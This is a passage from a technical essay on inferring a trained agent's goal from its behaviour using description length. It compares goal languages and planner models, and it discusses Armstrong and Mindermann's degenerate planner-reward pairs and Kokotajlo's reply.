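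Equivalence also depends on which situations the analyst considers. "Reach the coin" and "move right" lead to the same moves on every training level. An analyst who checked only those levels would put both goals in one class and could no longer ask which one the agent pursues. The check has to include situations the agent might meet later.

### Logical formulas and automata

Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017) encountered such a case in an experiment in *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*. They wrote goals in linear temporal logic, which combines basic statements such as "the room is clean" with operators such as "always", "eventually", "next" and "until". They measured a formula's complexity by its number of symbols. They measured fit by the smallest number of time steps one would have to skip for the formula to hold, with later steps counting for less, minus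 the number expected from random behaviour. They then looked for formulas that no other formula beat on both complexity and fit, rather than adding the two together.

In one test, a simulated vacuum cleaner with a small battery had to clean a dirty room. The data were three identical demonstrations of 10 steps. An evolutionary search with 100 formulas per generation ran for 50 generations, and Kasenberg and Scheutz repeated it 20 times. These are the results when they judged fit by the agent's actions:

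| Formula | Symbols | Fit (lower is better) | Runs that returned it |
|---|---|---|---|
| always: the room is clean | 2 | −72.74 | 20 |
| always: eventually the room is clean | 3 | −75.16 | 20 |
| always: vacuum next until the room is clean (the actual goal) | 5 | −75.11 | 0 |

The three-symbol formula is shorter than the actual goal and fits slightly better, so the search never returned the actual goal. Kasenberg and Scheutz think the simpler formulas arguably describe the behaviour better, because they generate identical trajectories. That view is reasonable for this room, but if a second machine could also clean it, an agent with the shorter goal might leave the work to that machine, while an agent with the actual goal would keep vacuuming.

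Symbol counts can be converted into bits. The vacuum cleaner's world has 7 basic statements, and the logic adds 2 constants and 8 operators, so each of the 17 symbols takes about 4.1 bits. The three-symbol formula takes about 12 bits and the actual goal about 20. Doubling the vocabulary would add one bit to every symbol, so adding primitive words shortens the goals that use them but lengthens all the others.

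In the other test, the agent kept trying for a good outcome that had a 1 per cent chance. When Kasenberg and Scheutz judged fit by outcomes, 18 of 20 runs returned the impossible goal "always false", which is as short as the actual goal, "always good", and fit the outcomes equally well. When they judged fit by the agent's actions, all 20 runs returned the actual goal. This supports encoding an agent's actions, as the two-part score does, rather than their outcomes.

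Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Demonstration Informed Specification Search*, do combine the two costs in one sum. Their goals are finite automata, simple machines that read the colours of the tiles along an agent's route and classify the route as a success or a failure. The size of an automaton is the number of bits needed to list its states and the transitions between them. The search minimises

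size + θ · surprise

where surprise is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the goal gives to the demonstrations. They set θ to 1. Since size is in bits and surprise in nats, this is equivalent to a score in bits with λ = 1.44, so it penalises length somewhat more than the ordinary two-part score.

The test world was an 8-by-8 grid in which wind pushed the agent down with probability 1/32 at each move. The agent had to avoid lava and reach a recharging tile, and if it got wet it had to visit a drying tile before recharging. The search looks for a route that would make the demonstrations less surprising if its label were switched from success to failure or the reverse. It then generates small automata that agree with all the labels so far, and repeats.

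With two complete demonstrations and no other information about the task, the search found the drying rule and the rule that entering lava means failure. With one incomplete demonstration and the lava and recharging rules given in advance, it found a probable automaton in fewer than six iterations. It clearly outperformed a search through automata in order of size.

Some of this success depended on how Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues set up the language. They removed blank tiles from the labelled routes and merged repeated colours into one, which favours automata that don't count steps. A goal such as spending exactly three steps in water would have been hard to describe. The automata they found also differed from the actual task in places, largely because no behaviour within the grid and the 15-step planning horizon could reveal the difference.

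Later work kept the same objective and changed the language. *Learning Deterministic Finite Automata Decompositions from Examples and Demonstrations* (2022) describes a task as several small automata and joins their descriptions end to end. This can save many bits, because a single automaton that enforces two independent rules may need a state for every combination of their states. For two rules with 5 states each, that could mean 25 states instead of 10. *L\*LM* (2024) also keeps the objective but adds a language model as a source of information about the task.

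### Programs that compute reward

Programs can express goals with bonuses, counts and sequences of events. In *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs*, Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2024) collected 98 games that people had invented for a simulated child's bedroom and translated them by hand into a small programming language. They then trained a scoring function to distinguish these games from randomly corrupted versions, using 89 features of each program, including the size and depth of its syntax tree. Program length therefore affects the score, but the score measures how much a program resembles a human game, not how well it explains a record of behaviour. At most, the score could stand in for the hypothesis's description length.

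Their counts also suggest how to choose codewords. The games contain 126 distinct structures. The five most common account for 47.5 per cent of all uses, and the 63 that occur only once account for about 12 per cent. A code matched to these frequencies would use about 3.4 bits for a typical structure in the top five and 9 bits for one that occurs only once. *Modeling Goal Selection with Program Synthesis* (Byers, Zhao and Niv) similarly uses a handcrafted grammar of reward functions to define a human-like prior over goals. But the goals people like to invent may be a poor guide to the goals of trained agents.

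A longer program doesn't necessarily describe a more demanding goal. In the ball-launching game, Davidson and colleagues found that programs with more parts tended to reward a slightly larger share of the possible shots (a correlation of 0.22). They think people often use the extra parts to add bonuses.

Language models can now write reward programs. In *GRACE* (2025), a code-writing model examines expert demonstrations, then writes reward programs and refines them through evolutionary search. The paper reports that the rewards are highly accurate and generalise well to held-out data. One argument for using code is that reward functions are often far simpler to express than the policies that maximise them.

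A system like this could propose goals that an analyst would never think of, but the analyst still needs a rule for measuring their length. A program that calls a library function for the coin's position is short for the same reason that "reach the coin" is short in the object language. The analyst therefore has to decide in advance whether the library counts toward the description length.

### Short for the analyst, easy for the network

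None of these lengths measures how easily a neural network learns a goal. Orseau and colleagues give the example of the policy network in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. The description "It wants to win at the game of Go" is very short, while a mechanical description would be mostly a long list of apparently arbitrary weights.

Training may not find a network even when the network itself has a short description. Shaw and colleagues hand-built a solution to an algorithmic task for a Transformer, the type of network behind most language models. It was highly compressible and generalised well, and their description-length objective favoured it, but standard training methods starting from random weights failed to find such a solution.

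Networks may also favour another kind of simplicity. Xu and Rivera cite a 2019 finding by Rahaman and colleagues that deep learning is biased toward low-frequency functions, roughly those whose output changes slowly as the input changes. A short sentence can describe a function whose output changes abruptly. Under "go right if the number of yellow pixels is odd", turning a single pixel yellow reverses the action, so the rule should be hard for a network with this bias to learn.

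The 49 bits for "reach the coin" could greatly exaggerate how hard the coin is to learn, even though the screen language describes pixels, which are what the network receives. Many image-processing networks apply the same small filters across the whole picture, which makes them well suited to detecting a 4-by-4 pattern. "Move right" may be easy because a network in the simplified game can always go right without detecting anything, and neither language captures this.

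For predicting which goal training tends to produce, the best prior would come from the results of past training runs. Suppose that 80 of 100 networks trained in the same way pursued "move right" and 20 pursued the coin. For the next network, the two hypotheses would have code lengths of about 0.3 and 2.3 bits, whatever words the analyst uses to state them. Without such data, the code lengths mainly reflect the analyst's vocabulary.

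### Safeguards

The most important precaution is to fix the language before seeing the test behaviour. Suppose an analyst noticed that the agent turned back only for nearby coins, and then added a 4-bit word meaning "coin if within two cells, otherwise right". This would shorten the goal's description from 22 bits to 4 and reduce its total on the 120 choices from 56.4 bits to 38.4. The goal would then beat "move right", which has a total of 48.7 bits, although the agent's behaviour is the same. If a new word is necessary, the analyst should count the bits in its definition as part of the hypothesis's length.

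It also helps to report the scores in several languages, preferably ones designed for other purposes. For the coin game, these could be the object names in the game's code, a description of the screen and a general programming language. If the ranking changes between languages, the analyst should say so and look for more situations in which the goals predict different actions.

Finally, the analyst should report the difference in residual code length, which is how much the hypothesis code lengths would have to change to reverse the ranking. For the original agent, this difference is the 45.4 bits found earlier, and on the training levels alone it is zero.

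This threshold depends on the code used for the errors. If the 120 choices form one continuous run and the analyst uses the Markov code, the difference in error code length falls to 6.5 bits. "Move right" then leads by only 2.5 bits in the object language, and a language that made it 7 bits longer than "reach the coin" would reverse the ranking.

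## How the assumed planner turns a goal into predictions

The residual code lengths so far came from a planner that takes a best action except for occasional errors. Other planners give the same goal different residual code lengths, so the choice of planner can determine which goal ranks first.

### Three planners

Let Q(s,a) be the value of action a in situation s if the agent then acts as well as possible.

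The worked example uses the *ε-greedy* planner, whose predictions depend only on which actions have the highest Q. If m of the n available actions tie for best, each of them has probability (1 − ε)/m, and each other action has probability ε/(n − m).

The *Boltzmann* planner also depends on how much better one action is than another:

P(a|s) = exp(βQ(s,a)) / Σ_b exp(βQ(s,b))

The sum runs over all available actions b. Every action is equally likely when β is 0, and the best action becomes almost certain as β grows. Taking logarithms shows that an action of value Q takes 1.44 · β · (Q_best − Q) more bits to encode than the best one.

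The *maximum-entropy trajectory model* assigns probabilities to whole routes instead of single actions. The probability of a route τ is proportional to exp(R(τ)), where R(τ) is the total reward along it. Langosco and colleagues describe this as a popular choice and credit it to a 2008 paper by Ziebart and colleagues. The probability of a first step is the sum of the probabilities of all routes that begin with it, so a step that leaves many good routes open can be more likely than the first step of the best route.

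This simple formula suits games without chance events. Where luck matters, it would treat a lucky outcome as something the agent had chosen. A related planner, *maximum causal entropy*, avoids this by choosing the policy that maximises

E[Σ γ^t (R + αH)]

Here γ is the discount factor, R is the reward at step t, H is the entropy of the agent's choice at that step (a measure of its unpredictability), and α is the weight given to that entropy.

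### A hesitation and a fatal blunder

Suppose the agent is standing in front of an enemy. Jumping over it at once has a value of 9. Waiting first has a value of 8.8, because the reward comes later. Walking into the enemy ends the episode and has a value of 0. For the trajectory model, assume that four routes begin with waiting, each with a total reward of 8.8, and that one route begins with each of the other actions. These are the costs in bits:

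| Action | Value | ε-greedy, ε = 0.1 | Boltzmann, β = 1 | Boltzmann, β = 10 | Maximum-entropy trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| jump at once | 9 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 2.1 |
| wait | 8.8 | 4.3 | 1.2 | 3.1 | 0.4 |
| walk into the enemy | 0 | 4.3 | 13.8 | 130.0 | 15.1 |

Under the ε-greedy planner, a brief hesitation adds as many bits to the description length as a fatal blunder. Under the Boltzmann planner the blunder adds more, which is useful if one candidate goal includes a large penalty for dying and another doesn't. Both goals may have the same best actions, but they differ in how much worse a risky action is than the best one.

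The Boltzmann planner can also penalise mistakes too heavily. With β = 10, a single blunder adds 130 bits to the description length, more than listing all 120 choices in the worked example would. If the network failed to recognise one enemy, that frame could determine the result of the whole comparison. A simple precaution is to assume that the agent acts at random 1 per cent of the time. Each of the three actions then has a probability of at least 1/300, so none can add more than about 8.2 bits.

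The predictions also depend on the units of reward. If the coin's reward is 1 instead of 10, the Boltzmann planner needs a β ten times as large to make the same predictions. An analyst can average over a list of values for β, as Orseau and colleagues did for ε, using 50 equally weighted values, when they allowed goals to switch. Averaging over 50 equally weighted values makes the description at most 5.6 bits longer than if the best value were known in advance.

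### How people infer goals

People seem to reason in a similar way when they watch someone move. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (*Action understanding as inverse planning*, 2009) showed 16 people animations of an alien moving through a simple maze with three marked goals. The animations paused at various points, and participants rated how likely each goal was. Baker and colleagues compared these ratings with the posterior probabilities from a Boltzmann planner in which each step carried a small penalty until the agent reached its goal.

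A model in which the alien kept a single goal correlated with the ratings at 0.82. Allowing the goal to change raised the correlation to 0.97. In a second experiment, another 16 people saw a longer path and judged what the alien's goal had been at an earlier point. The correlation was 0.57 for the single-goal model and 0.95 for the model with changing goals.

The single-goal model could account for a detour only as noise, so its best-fitting β was low. In the first experiment it was 0.5, compared with 2 for the changing-goal model. At β = 2, a step one unit worse than the best step takes 2.9 more bits to encode, but at β = 0.5 it takes only 0.7 more. Leaving goal changes out of the planner therefore made every step weaker evidence. These correlations measure how well the model matches human judgment, which can be wrong about an agent's goal.

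### An agent that always does the opposite

A planner also includes an assumption about whether agents tend to act in ways that further their goals. In one of Langosco and colleagues' tests, the agent could pass through the wall at the end of the level, and it did so in all 114 trials. If we treat each trial as one choice between passing through and staying, every choice was the best one if the goal was "move right" and an error if it was "stay at the wall".

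If ε can take any value from 0 to 1, the marks take log₂ 115 + log₂ C(114,k) bits, where k is the number of errors. C(114,0) and C(114,114) are both 1, so the residual for both goals is log₂ 115, or 6.8 bits. "Stay at the wall" does as well as "move right" because the average includes error rates close to 1, which describe an agent that wants to stay at the wall but almost always does the opposite.

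Now suppose the analyst allows only values of ε below one half, again with equal weight on each. The two probabilities become

2 ∫₀^½ (1 − ε)^114 dε = 2(1 − 2^(−115))/115

2 ∫₀^½ ε^114 dε = 2 · 2^(−115)/115

The first corresponds to 5.8 bits and the second to 120.8. The second is longer than a plain list of the 114 choices, so "stay at the wall" no longer explains anything. A lower limit on ε widens the gap further:

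| Values allowed for ε | Every choice best | Every choice an error | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 0 |
| 0 to 1/2 | 5.8 | 120.8 | 115 |
| 0 to 1/10 | 3.5 | 385.5 | 382 |

The agent's behaviour is the same in every row, so only the assumption that agents tend toward their goals separates one goal from another. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof about reversed rewards shows that this problem isn't limited to the ε-greedy planner.

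The earlier example, where the agent went right in 18 of 20 shifted choices, used the same assumption. If ε is unrestricted, "move right" and "reach the coin" both have a residual cost of 12.0 bits on those 20 choices alone. If ε must be below one half, the cost is 11.0 bits for "move right" and 24.1 bits for "reach the coin". The limit made little difference in the full record because the 100 training choices had already shown that the agent rarely acts against either goal.

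The tie is exact only when there are two actions. With four moves and one best move, each error adds a further 1.58 bits, as before, so 114 errors add 181 bits even if ε is unrestricted. A limit of one half is also somewhat arbitrary with four moves, because an agent moving at random would make errors three quarters of the time. If the analyst wants to assume only that the agent does at least as well as chance, the limit should be 3/4.

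### When the planner is wrong

Limiting ε helps only if the agent is reasonably good at pursuing its real goal. If the agent lacks a skill that the assumed planner has, the resulting errors count as evidence against that goal.

Suppose the 18 shifted choices in which the agent went right came from levels where the coin lay beyond a gap that the agent couldn't jump. If the assumed planner can jump any gap, all 18 choices count as errors under "reach the coin", and the total is 98.1 bits, as before. If the planner has the same limit as the agent, left and right are equally good, because neither leads to the coin, so each of these choices takes 1 bit and needs no mark. Including the limit therefore cuts the total for "reach the coin" to 61.0 bits, and the lead of "move right" from 49.4 bits to 12.3.

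Limited sight can cause a more misleading result. In the doubled record of 240 choices, the best hypothesis was "go to the coin if it is within two cells, otherwise right". But an agent that wants the coin wherever it is would behave the same way if it could see only two cells and explored to the right when it saw nothing. With a planner that assumes full sight, "reach the coin" leaves a residual of 173.2 bits, compared with 64.9 for the conditional goal. With a planner that assumes the limited sight and the exploration rule, both goals leave 64.9 bits. "Reach the coin" takes 12 fewer bits to state, so its total description is shorter if the analyst can describe the limited sight and the exploration rule in fewer than 12 bits.

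The conditional goal did well in the original comparison because it described the agent's limited sight as if it were a preference. Random errors don't help a rival goal in this way, because they have no pattern for it to describe. But errors that follow a pattern can make a false goal win, and more data of the same kind will only increase its lead. Mistaking limited sight for a preference matters in practice because, if a sign showed where a distant coin was, the short-sighted agent might follow it, while an agent with the conditional goal would ignore it.

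*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives similar examples from a navigation task with good and bad squares. An agent that plans only a few steps ahead goes to a small nearby reward and never considers a larger one farther away. If we assume the agent plans far ahead, it seems to prefer the small reward. An overconfident agent underestimates its chance of slipping and takes the shortest path beside a large area of bad squares, so it may seem not to mind them.

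The assumed planner can affect whether a goal seems to explain the behaviour at all. In one test by Orseau and colleagues, a simulated system headed for one balloon and then turned toward another. Encoding its moves took 133 bits using goals that couldn't change and 93 bits using rules that only react to the surroundings, so the rules seemed to explain the behaviour better. When the planner allowed the goal to switch, the encoding using goals fell to 44 bits.

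### How much error can the planner contain?

Inverse reinforcement learning has the same problem because it also assumes a planner. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) study when the inferred reward is still correct even though the agent's planner differs from the assumed one. They assume unlimited data, so more observation wouldn't remove the errors they study.

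If we want to know only which actions are best for the agent's goal, we can use the Boltzmann planner even when the agent doesn't follow the Boltzmann formula. The agent only has to take every action with nonzero probability and take its best actions more often than any others. An ε-greedy agent meets this condition if ε is small enough. The agent that can't jump the gap doesn't meet it if the planner models the jump as possible, because the agent usually goes right where left is best under that model.

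A planner that never makes errors tolerates no misspecification. The requirements are also stricter if the inferred reward must rank all policies correctly, including poor ones. The Boltzmann planner then tolerates only a wrong β, and maximum causal entropy only a wrong α.

With any of these planners, a slightly wrong discount factor or model of how actions change the world can lead to a badly wrong inferred reward. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, when both rank all policies identically, to 1. They found that an arbitrarily small error of either kind can put the inferred reward about 0.5 from the true one, which they describe as nearly orthogonal.

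The cancelling rewards from the discussion of hypothesis languages explain why. Adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward at each step does not change the behavior of an agent with discount γ. If the analyst assumes a slightly different discount γ′, the terms no longer fully cancel, and (γ − γ′)Φ(s′) remains at each step. Φ can be arbitrarily large, so this remainder can outweigh the rest of the reward.

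This is a worst case over all possible reward functions, and a short list of goals may not contain such a pair. Skalse and Abate give the example of rewards for a single transition, where the discount doesn't affect which policies are best. "Reach the coin" is close to this case. A goal that trades off several things is more sensitive to the discount. If an agent can collect either a coin with reward 10 in 20 steps or a gem with reward 3 in 5 steps, the coin has the higher value at a discount of 0.95 (3.6 against 2.3), but the gem does at 0.9 (1.8 against 1.2). An analyst can check for this by planning with several discounts and seeing whether the best actions in the record change.

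Description-length methods can fail even if the planner is wrong only about which situations are difficult. Grünwald and Langford's *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification* studies rules that predict a yes-or-no label. It uses nearly the same code as the worked example, with one error rate for all inputs. In its construction, one good rule is wrong 20 per cent of the time, and infinitely many bad rules are always right on easy cases but no better than a coin toss on hard ones.

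If 70 per cent of cases are hard, each bad rule has a long-run error rate of 35 per cent. But there are so many bad rules that one of them will have guessed every hard case in the record correctly. Identifying that rule takes about one bit per hard case, or 0.70 bits per case, while describing the good rule's errors takes about 0.72 bits per case. The lucky rule therefore has the shorter total description however long the record gets, although which rule is lucky keeps changing.

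This proof doesn't apply to a comparison of two fixed goals, because neither can keep being replaced by another that happens to fit the record better. The result is more worrying for an automatic search through a rich language of reward programs, which could keep finding new exceptions that fit the record by chance. Grünwald and Langford prove that a different method, which minimises an upper bound on the error rate, does approach the best available rule.

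### Learning the planner from behaviour

Any fixed planner is likely to be wrong, so Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner along with the reward. They used a neural network that takes a map and a reward function and outputs a policy, and they assumed that the agent plans in the same way in similar environments. In one version, they first trained the network on tasks where they knew the agent's reward, then kept the network fixed and inferred the rewards in other tasks. In the other, they knew none of the rewards, so they pushed the network toward optimal planning to rule out the explanation that the agent minimises its reward.

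Their results were mixed. Learning the planner could give better rewards than assuming the wrong bias, but the neural network planned less accurately than an exact algorithm, and this loss outweighed the gain from learning. They concluded that, for the foreseeable future, methods would need to compromise between learning from data and building in known biases. More accurate networks could change this balance.

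One such compromise is to fit a few parameters with a clear meaning. In *Inverse Decision Modeling*, Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2021) define planners broadly enough to include mistaken beliefs about the environment, biased updating of those beliefs and limits on the complexity of decisions. For the coin game, an analyst might fit only the distance at which the agent can see a coin. Encoding that distance takes about 4 bits for 240 choices by the usual rule of half a logarithm per parameter, plus a constant and the bits needed to describe what the parameter does. That is far less than the 108 bits that limited sight added to "reach the coin".

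### Setting the planner before the comparison

When all the rival goals share one planner, the bits that describe it cancel when we compare the goals. Sharing a planner also stops the analyst from tailoring it to a favoured goal. If each goal can have its own planner, the bits needed to specify that choice must count toward the length of the goal's hypothesis. Picking one of 100 planner settings, for example, takes 6.6 bits. But a shared planner can still favour a false goal, as the full-sight planner did, so the analyst should repeat the comparison with several shared planners.

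Some of the agent's abilities can be established separately. The designer of an artificial agent knows what part of the level its network receives as input, how actions work in the game and which discount factor the training used, all of which would be uncertain with people. These facts narrow down the possible planners but don't determine which one is right, because the trained network may behave as if it had a different discount factor or ignore part of its input.

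Skills are harder to measure because an agent may not use a skill that doesn't serve its goal. An agent that always goes right will never show whether it can jump left. The analyst could build a level with the coin at the right-hand end, where the only route first requires a jump left over a gap. An agent seeking either the coin or the right-hand end has a reason to make that jump. If it succeeds there but ignores a coin across a similar gap elsewhere, lack of skill is a poor explanation.

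Fitting the planner on tasks with known goals is difficult for trained agents, because the analyst knows the training reward but not whether the agent is pursuing it. Treating the reward as the agent's goal would assume the answer that the comparison is meant to find. The analyst can avoid this problem by fitting the planner on levels where all the rival hypotheses predict the same actions, because any departure from those actions is an error under every candidate goal.

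In the worked example, the agent's error rate in the training levels is 5 per cent. If the analyst fixes ε at that value, the 20 choices in the shifted levels separate "move right" from "reach the coin" by 68 bits, compared with 45.4 bits when the code averages over ε. The larger figure is justified only if the agent is as competent in the shifted levels as it was in training. If the shift also made the game harder, the agent would make more errors in pursuing its true goal, and a fixed rate of 5 per cent would exaggerate the evidence.

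## Whether simplicity can separate a goal from a planner

After fitting an error rate on the training levels, the analyst must still decide what kind of planner the agent has. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the score can't be used to decide this too, by counting the bits in each pair of planner and goal and keeping the pair with the shortest total. They offer a proof that holds for any agent, and a conjecture about people that they support with informal arguments.

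The analyst is assumed to know the agent's entire policy already, meaning the action it would take in every possible situation, so further observation can't help. The policy is deterministic, although it may depend on the whole history and may imitate randomness. A planner p and a reward function R are *compatible* with a policy π if p(R) = π.

An agent's policy alone doesn't rule out any goal. For every policy and every reward function, some planner maps the reward function to the policy, because a planner may output the same policy whatever reward function it receives. This makes it hard for a system to help the agent get what it wants. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 2017 result by Everitt and colleagues that, whatever such a system does, its loss under some reward function is at least half the largest possible loss.

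### Three pairs that always fit

Consider again the short-sighted agent, which wants the coin wherever it is but sees only two cells and explores to the right when it sees nothing. Suppose it never makes random errors. Call this goal and planner the reasonable pair, since Armstrong and Mindermann use "reasonable" for pairs that match human judgments about rationality. They construct three *degenerate pairs*, which reproduce the policy exactly but say nothing useful about what the agent wants:

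| Pair | Planner | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| indifferent | output this policy, whatever the reward | 0 for everything |
| greedy | take the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the action the policy takes, 0 for any other |
| anti-greedy | take the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the action the policy takes, 0 for any other |

If the coin lies two cells to the left, the agent goes left. The indifferent planner outputs "left" because the policy does. The greedy planner compares a reward of 1 for left with 0 for right and chooses left. The anti-greedy planner compares −1 for left with 0 for right and chooses left because it takes the lower reward. All three planners also match the agent in every other situation.

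The pairs differ in what they imply a more capable version of the agent would do. Under the reasonable pair, a version with better sight would go for distant coins. Under the greedy pair, running past a distant coin already counts as complete success. Under the anti-greedy pair, the agent fails at every step, and a competent version would do the opposite of everything it does now. Under the indifferent pair, the agent has no goal that it could get better at achieving.

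The construction behind the anti-greedy pair works for any pair. For a planner p, let −p be the planner that reverses the sign of the reward before planning, so −p(R) = p(−R). Applying −p to −R reverses the sign twice and gives p(R). The reasonable pair therefore has a counterpart in which the agent wants to avoid the coin but its planner reverses that goal, so it heads for every coin it sees.

### What the proof establishes

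Armstrong and Mindermann measure the length of a pair, made up of a planner p and a reward R, by its Kolmogorov complexity K(p,R), which is the length of the shortest program in a given language that outputs the pair. Starting from any compatible pair, a program can apply the planner to the reward to get the policy. It can then turn the policy into either a planner that ignores its input or a reward for following the policy in one more step, and add the missing half of the new pair in another. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward in the original pair also takes one step.

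A language is *c-reasonable* if none of these constructions adds more than c bits to the shortest description of any pair. This condition excludes contrived languages, such as one that encodes the reasonable pair as the single digit 0 and gives every other pair an extremely long description. The indifferent and greedy pairs each take three steps to construct, and the anti-greedy pair takes four. If each step takes 5 bits, the first two constructions add 15 bits each and the third adds 20, so the language is c-reasonable for c = 20.

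In a c-reasonable language, each degenerate pair is at most c bits longer than the shortest compatible pair (Proposition 7). This follows from applying the constructions to the shortest pair. Any compatible pair and its sign-reversed twin also differ in length by at most c bits (Proposition 8). The bound holds in both directions because reversing the signs again restores the original pair. Neither proof uses any fact about humans.

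From this, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that simplicity can't pick out the right pair. But in a two-part score each bit doubles the odds, so a 15-bit difference means odds of about 33,000 to 1, and a 20-bit difference about a million to 1. An analyst who interprets bits this way wouldn't call such pairs tied. Proposition 7 also gives only an upper limit on how much longer the degenerate pairs can be than the reasonable pair, so they could be 15 bits longer or thousands of bits shorter.

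The argument is stronger for the sign-reversed twin, which in this example is at most 5 bits longer, and even that difference depends on the vocabulary. Suppose each planner's description starts with one bit for "highest" or "lowest", and each reward's description starts with one bit for plus or minus. Then "highest value, plus one for the coin" and "lowest value, minus one for the coin" have the same length and predict the same actions. As with the always-wrong agent, only an assumption about planners can separate them.

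Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't obviously help. Armstrong and Mindermann consider measures that also penalise running time, but the indifferent pair takes about as long to run as the policy, so it still scores well. The greedy planner can also run the policy just once if it can read the reward's program, because it can then detect that the reward only checks whether an action matches the policy. Otherwise, it has to run the policy once for each action it compares.

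Limiting the length of only the planner or only the reward also fails, since the greedy pair has a very simple planner and the indifferent pair has the simplest possible reward. Requiring the two to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but it could still allow a mixed pair that uses the indifferent construction in some situations and the greedy one in the rest.

### The conjecture about people

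Let K(π) be the length of the policy's shortest description. No compatible pair can be much shorter than K(π), because any pair gives the policy in one step. The indifferent pair is longer than K(π) by at most two steps, or 10 bits in the example. It is therefore shorter than the reasonable pair whenever the reasonable pair exceeds K(π) by more than 10 bits.

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture (Conjecture 9) that for people the reasonable pair is not close to the shortest. They call the conjecture informal, and their arguments for it are mostly qualitative. One is that human biases are complicated. In an experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person's planner would have to state the size of every such effect.

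They also argue that a reasonable pair contains information that the policy lacks. In studies they cite, American and Indian observers explained the same behaviour differently, and people disagreed about which choices between certain gambles were rational. Some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Choosing one pair therefore means choosing whose judgment to follow. People have also studied rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple way to infer preferences from behaviour.

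*The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022) states the point about information as an inequality, H(R,p) > H(π), where H is entropy. The inequality holds whenever several possible pairs (R,p) give the same policy π, because knowing the policy then leaves the pair uncertain. But entropy measures uncertainty across all the pairs, so the inequality can't show that the reasonable pair has a longer description than the degenerate ones.

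### Kokotajlo's reply

Daniel Kokotajlo objected in 2019 that the degenerate pairs all contain the policy, and that the shortest way to write the policy may be "apply the reasonable planner to the reasonable reward". If so, the description of the indifferent pair contains the reasonable pair plus some extra instructions. In the 5-bit language it is 15 bits longer, so a search from short descriptions to long ones finds the reasonable pair first.

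This possibility is consistent with Propositions 7 and 8, so the dispute is about Conjecture 9. Kokotajlo argued that showing the reasonable pair to be complicated isn't enough, because a human policy is complicated too. He also compared the problem with physics, where one can always replace the laws of nature with an empty starting state and the single law "these events happen", using the real laws to write the list of events compactly. Most people don't conclude from this that preferring simple theories is useless in physics.

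Kokotajlo's example of a donor supports the ordinary use of simplicity. Someone gives little to charity, and does so conspicuously and ineffectively. One explanation is that the donor cares about the poor but has several separate failings. A shorter one is that the donor wants to look caring. Many people would prefer the second because it needs fewer special assumptions.

Armstrong agreed that the first half of the paper has much stronger formal support than the second. He wasn't very worried about the three degenerate pairs, since two bits of extra information would exclude them. But other pairs, almost as degenerate, would take their place, and anyone who kept excluding them would end up specifying the reasonable pair by hand. He also thought the reasonable pair seems simple to us only because people have a built-in ability to understand other minds, which is very hard to write as a program.

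Armstrong's main argument used a *bias function*, which gives the value the agent loses in each situation by not acting optimally for its goal. For the short-sighted agent, the loss is positive when an unseen coin lies to the left and zero when the agent heads for the coin. The degenerate pairs give trivial bias functions, with the same loss everywhere, while a reasonable pair for a person gives a very complicated one. Armstrong concluded that a reasonable pair should take longer to describe than the policy alone, because its description must produce both the policy and this function.

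That follows only if the bias function needs bits that aren't already in the shortest description of the policy. If the shortest description is the reasonable planner applied to the reasonable reward, a short program can read both parts and compute the bias function. Kokotajlo therefore replied that the argument is circular. Armstrong accepted that a simple route from policy to bias function might exist, but took the failure to find one as evidence against it. That failure is weak evidence, because nobody has a person's full policy or knows its shortest description.

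Armstrong's better answer on physics was that predicting events doesn't depend on how a theory divides them between laws and starting conditions. Someone who wants to satisfy a person's preferences does need to divide the person's planner from their reward function correctly, because a wrong division could lead to doing the opposite of what the person wants. Kokotajlo answered that physicists also need a division, to work out what would have happened under other conditions. But physicists can observe the same laws acting on many starting conditions, whereas nobody can give a person a new reward function and watch the same planner at work.

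The paper doesn't establish that simplicity would choose a degenerate pair for a human, and Kokotajlo didn't establish that it would choose the reasonable one. He said he didn't believe his own hypothesis, and he expected the simplest account of human behaviour to have many components, with philosophical debates about which of them count as the reward. The sign-reversed twin is a problem either way, because a description only a few bits shorter gives little protection against getting every preference backwards.

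### From people to trained networks

Propositions 7 and 8 apply to trained networks without change, but the evidence for Conjecture 9 doesn't, because it comes from human biases and disagreements about them. For an agent as simple as the short-sighted one, the bias function can be stated in one line. A real network may have many irregular failures, but the two-part score lets an analyst leave them in the residual term instead of listing them in the reasonable pair. That term is zero in Armstrong and Mindermann's setting because every pair must reproduce the whole policy.

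Allowing a residual doesn't remove the ambiguity as long as the planner is free to vary. In the record of 120 choices, "move right" took 6 bits and the marks for its 7 exceptions took 42.7, for a total of 48.7. An indifferent planner containing the instruction "go right, except at these seven choices" would leave no residual but need the same total, apart from a few bits of fixed wording. A reward for exactly the actions taken would also need about that many bits. The totals match because each description includes the list of exceptions, whether in the residual, the planner or the reward.

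A trained network also has a trivial pair, made up of its training run and the reward it was trained on. A planner is any function from reward functions to policies, and a training run is such a function once we fix the game, the network's architecture, the training program and the random seed. Given a reward of 10 for touching the coin, this function outputs the agent that runs past the coin. "This training run" and "reach the coin" are therefore a compatible pair for that agent.

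This pair could well be among the shortest, since a training program and a seed can take far fewer bits than the network's weights. But under this decomposition every network has its training reward as its goal, so goal misgeneralization could never happen. Kokotajlo's hypothesis could then be literally true, in that the shortest description of the policy contains the goal its designers intended, even if the agent pursues a different goal. Armstrong and Mindermann similarly reject treating human biases as optimal behaviour for ancestral environments, because this would assume that people's goals are roughly the same as evolution's.

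### An objective inferred from compression

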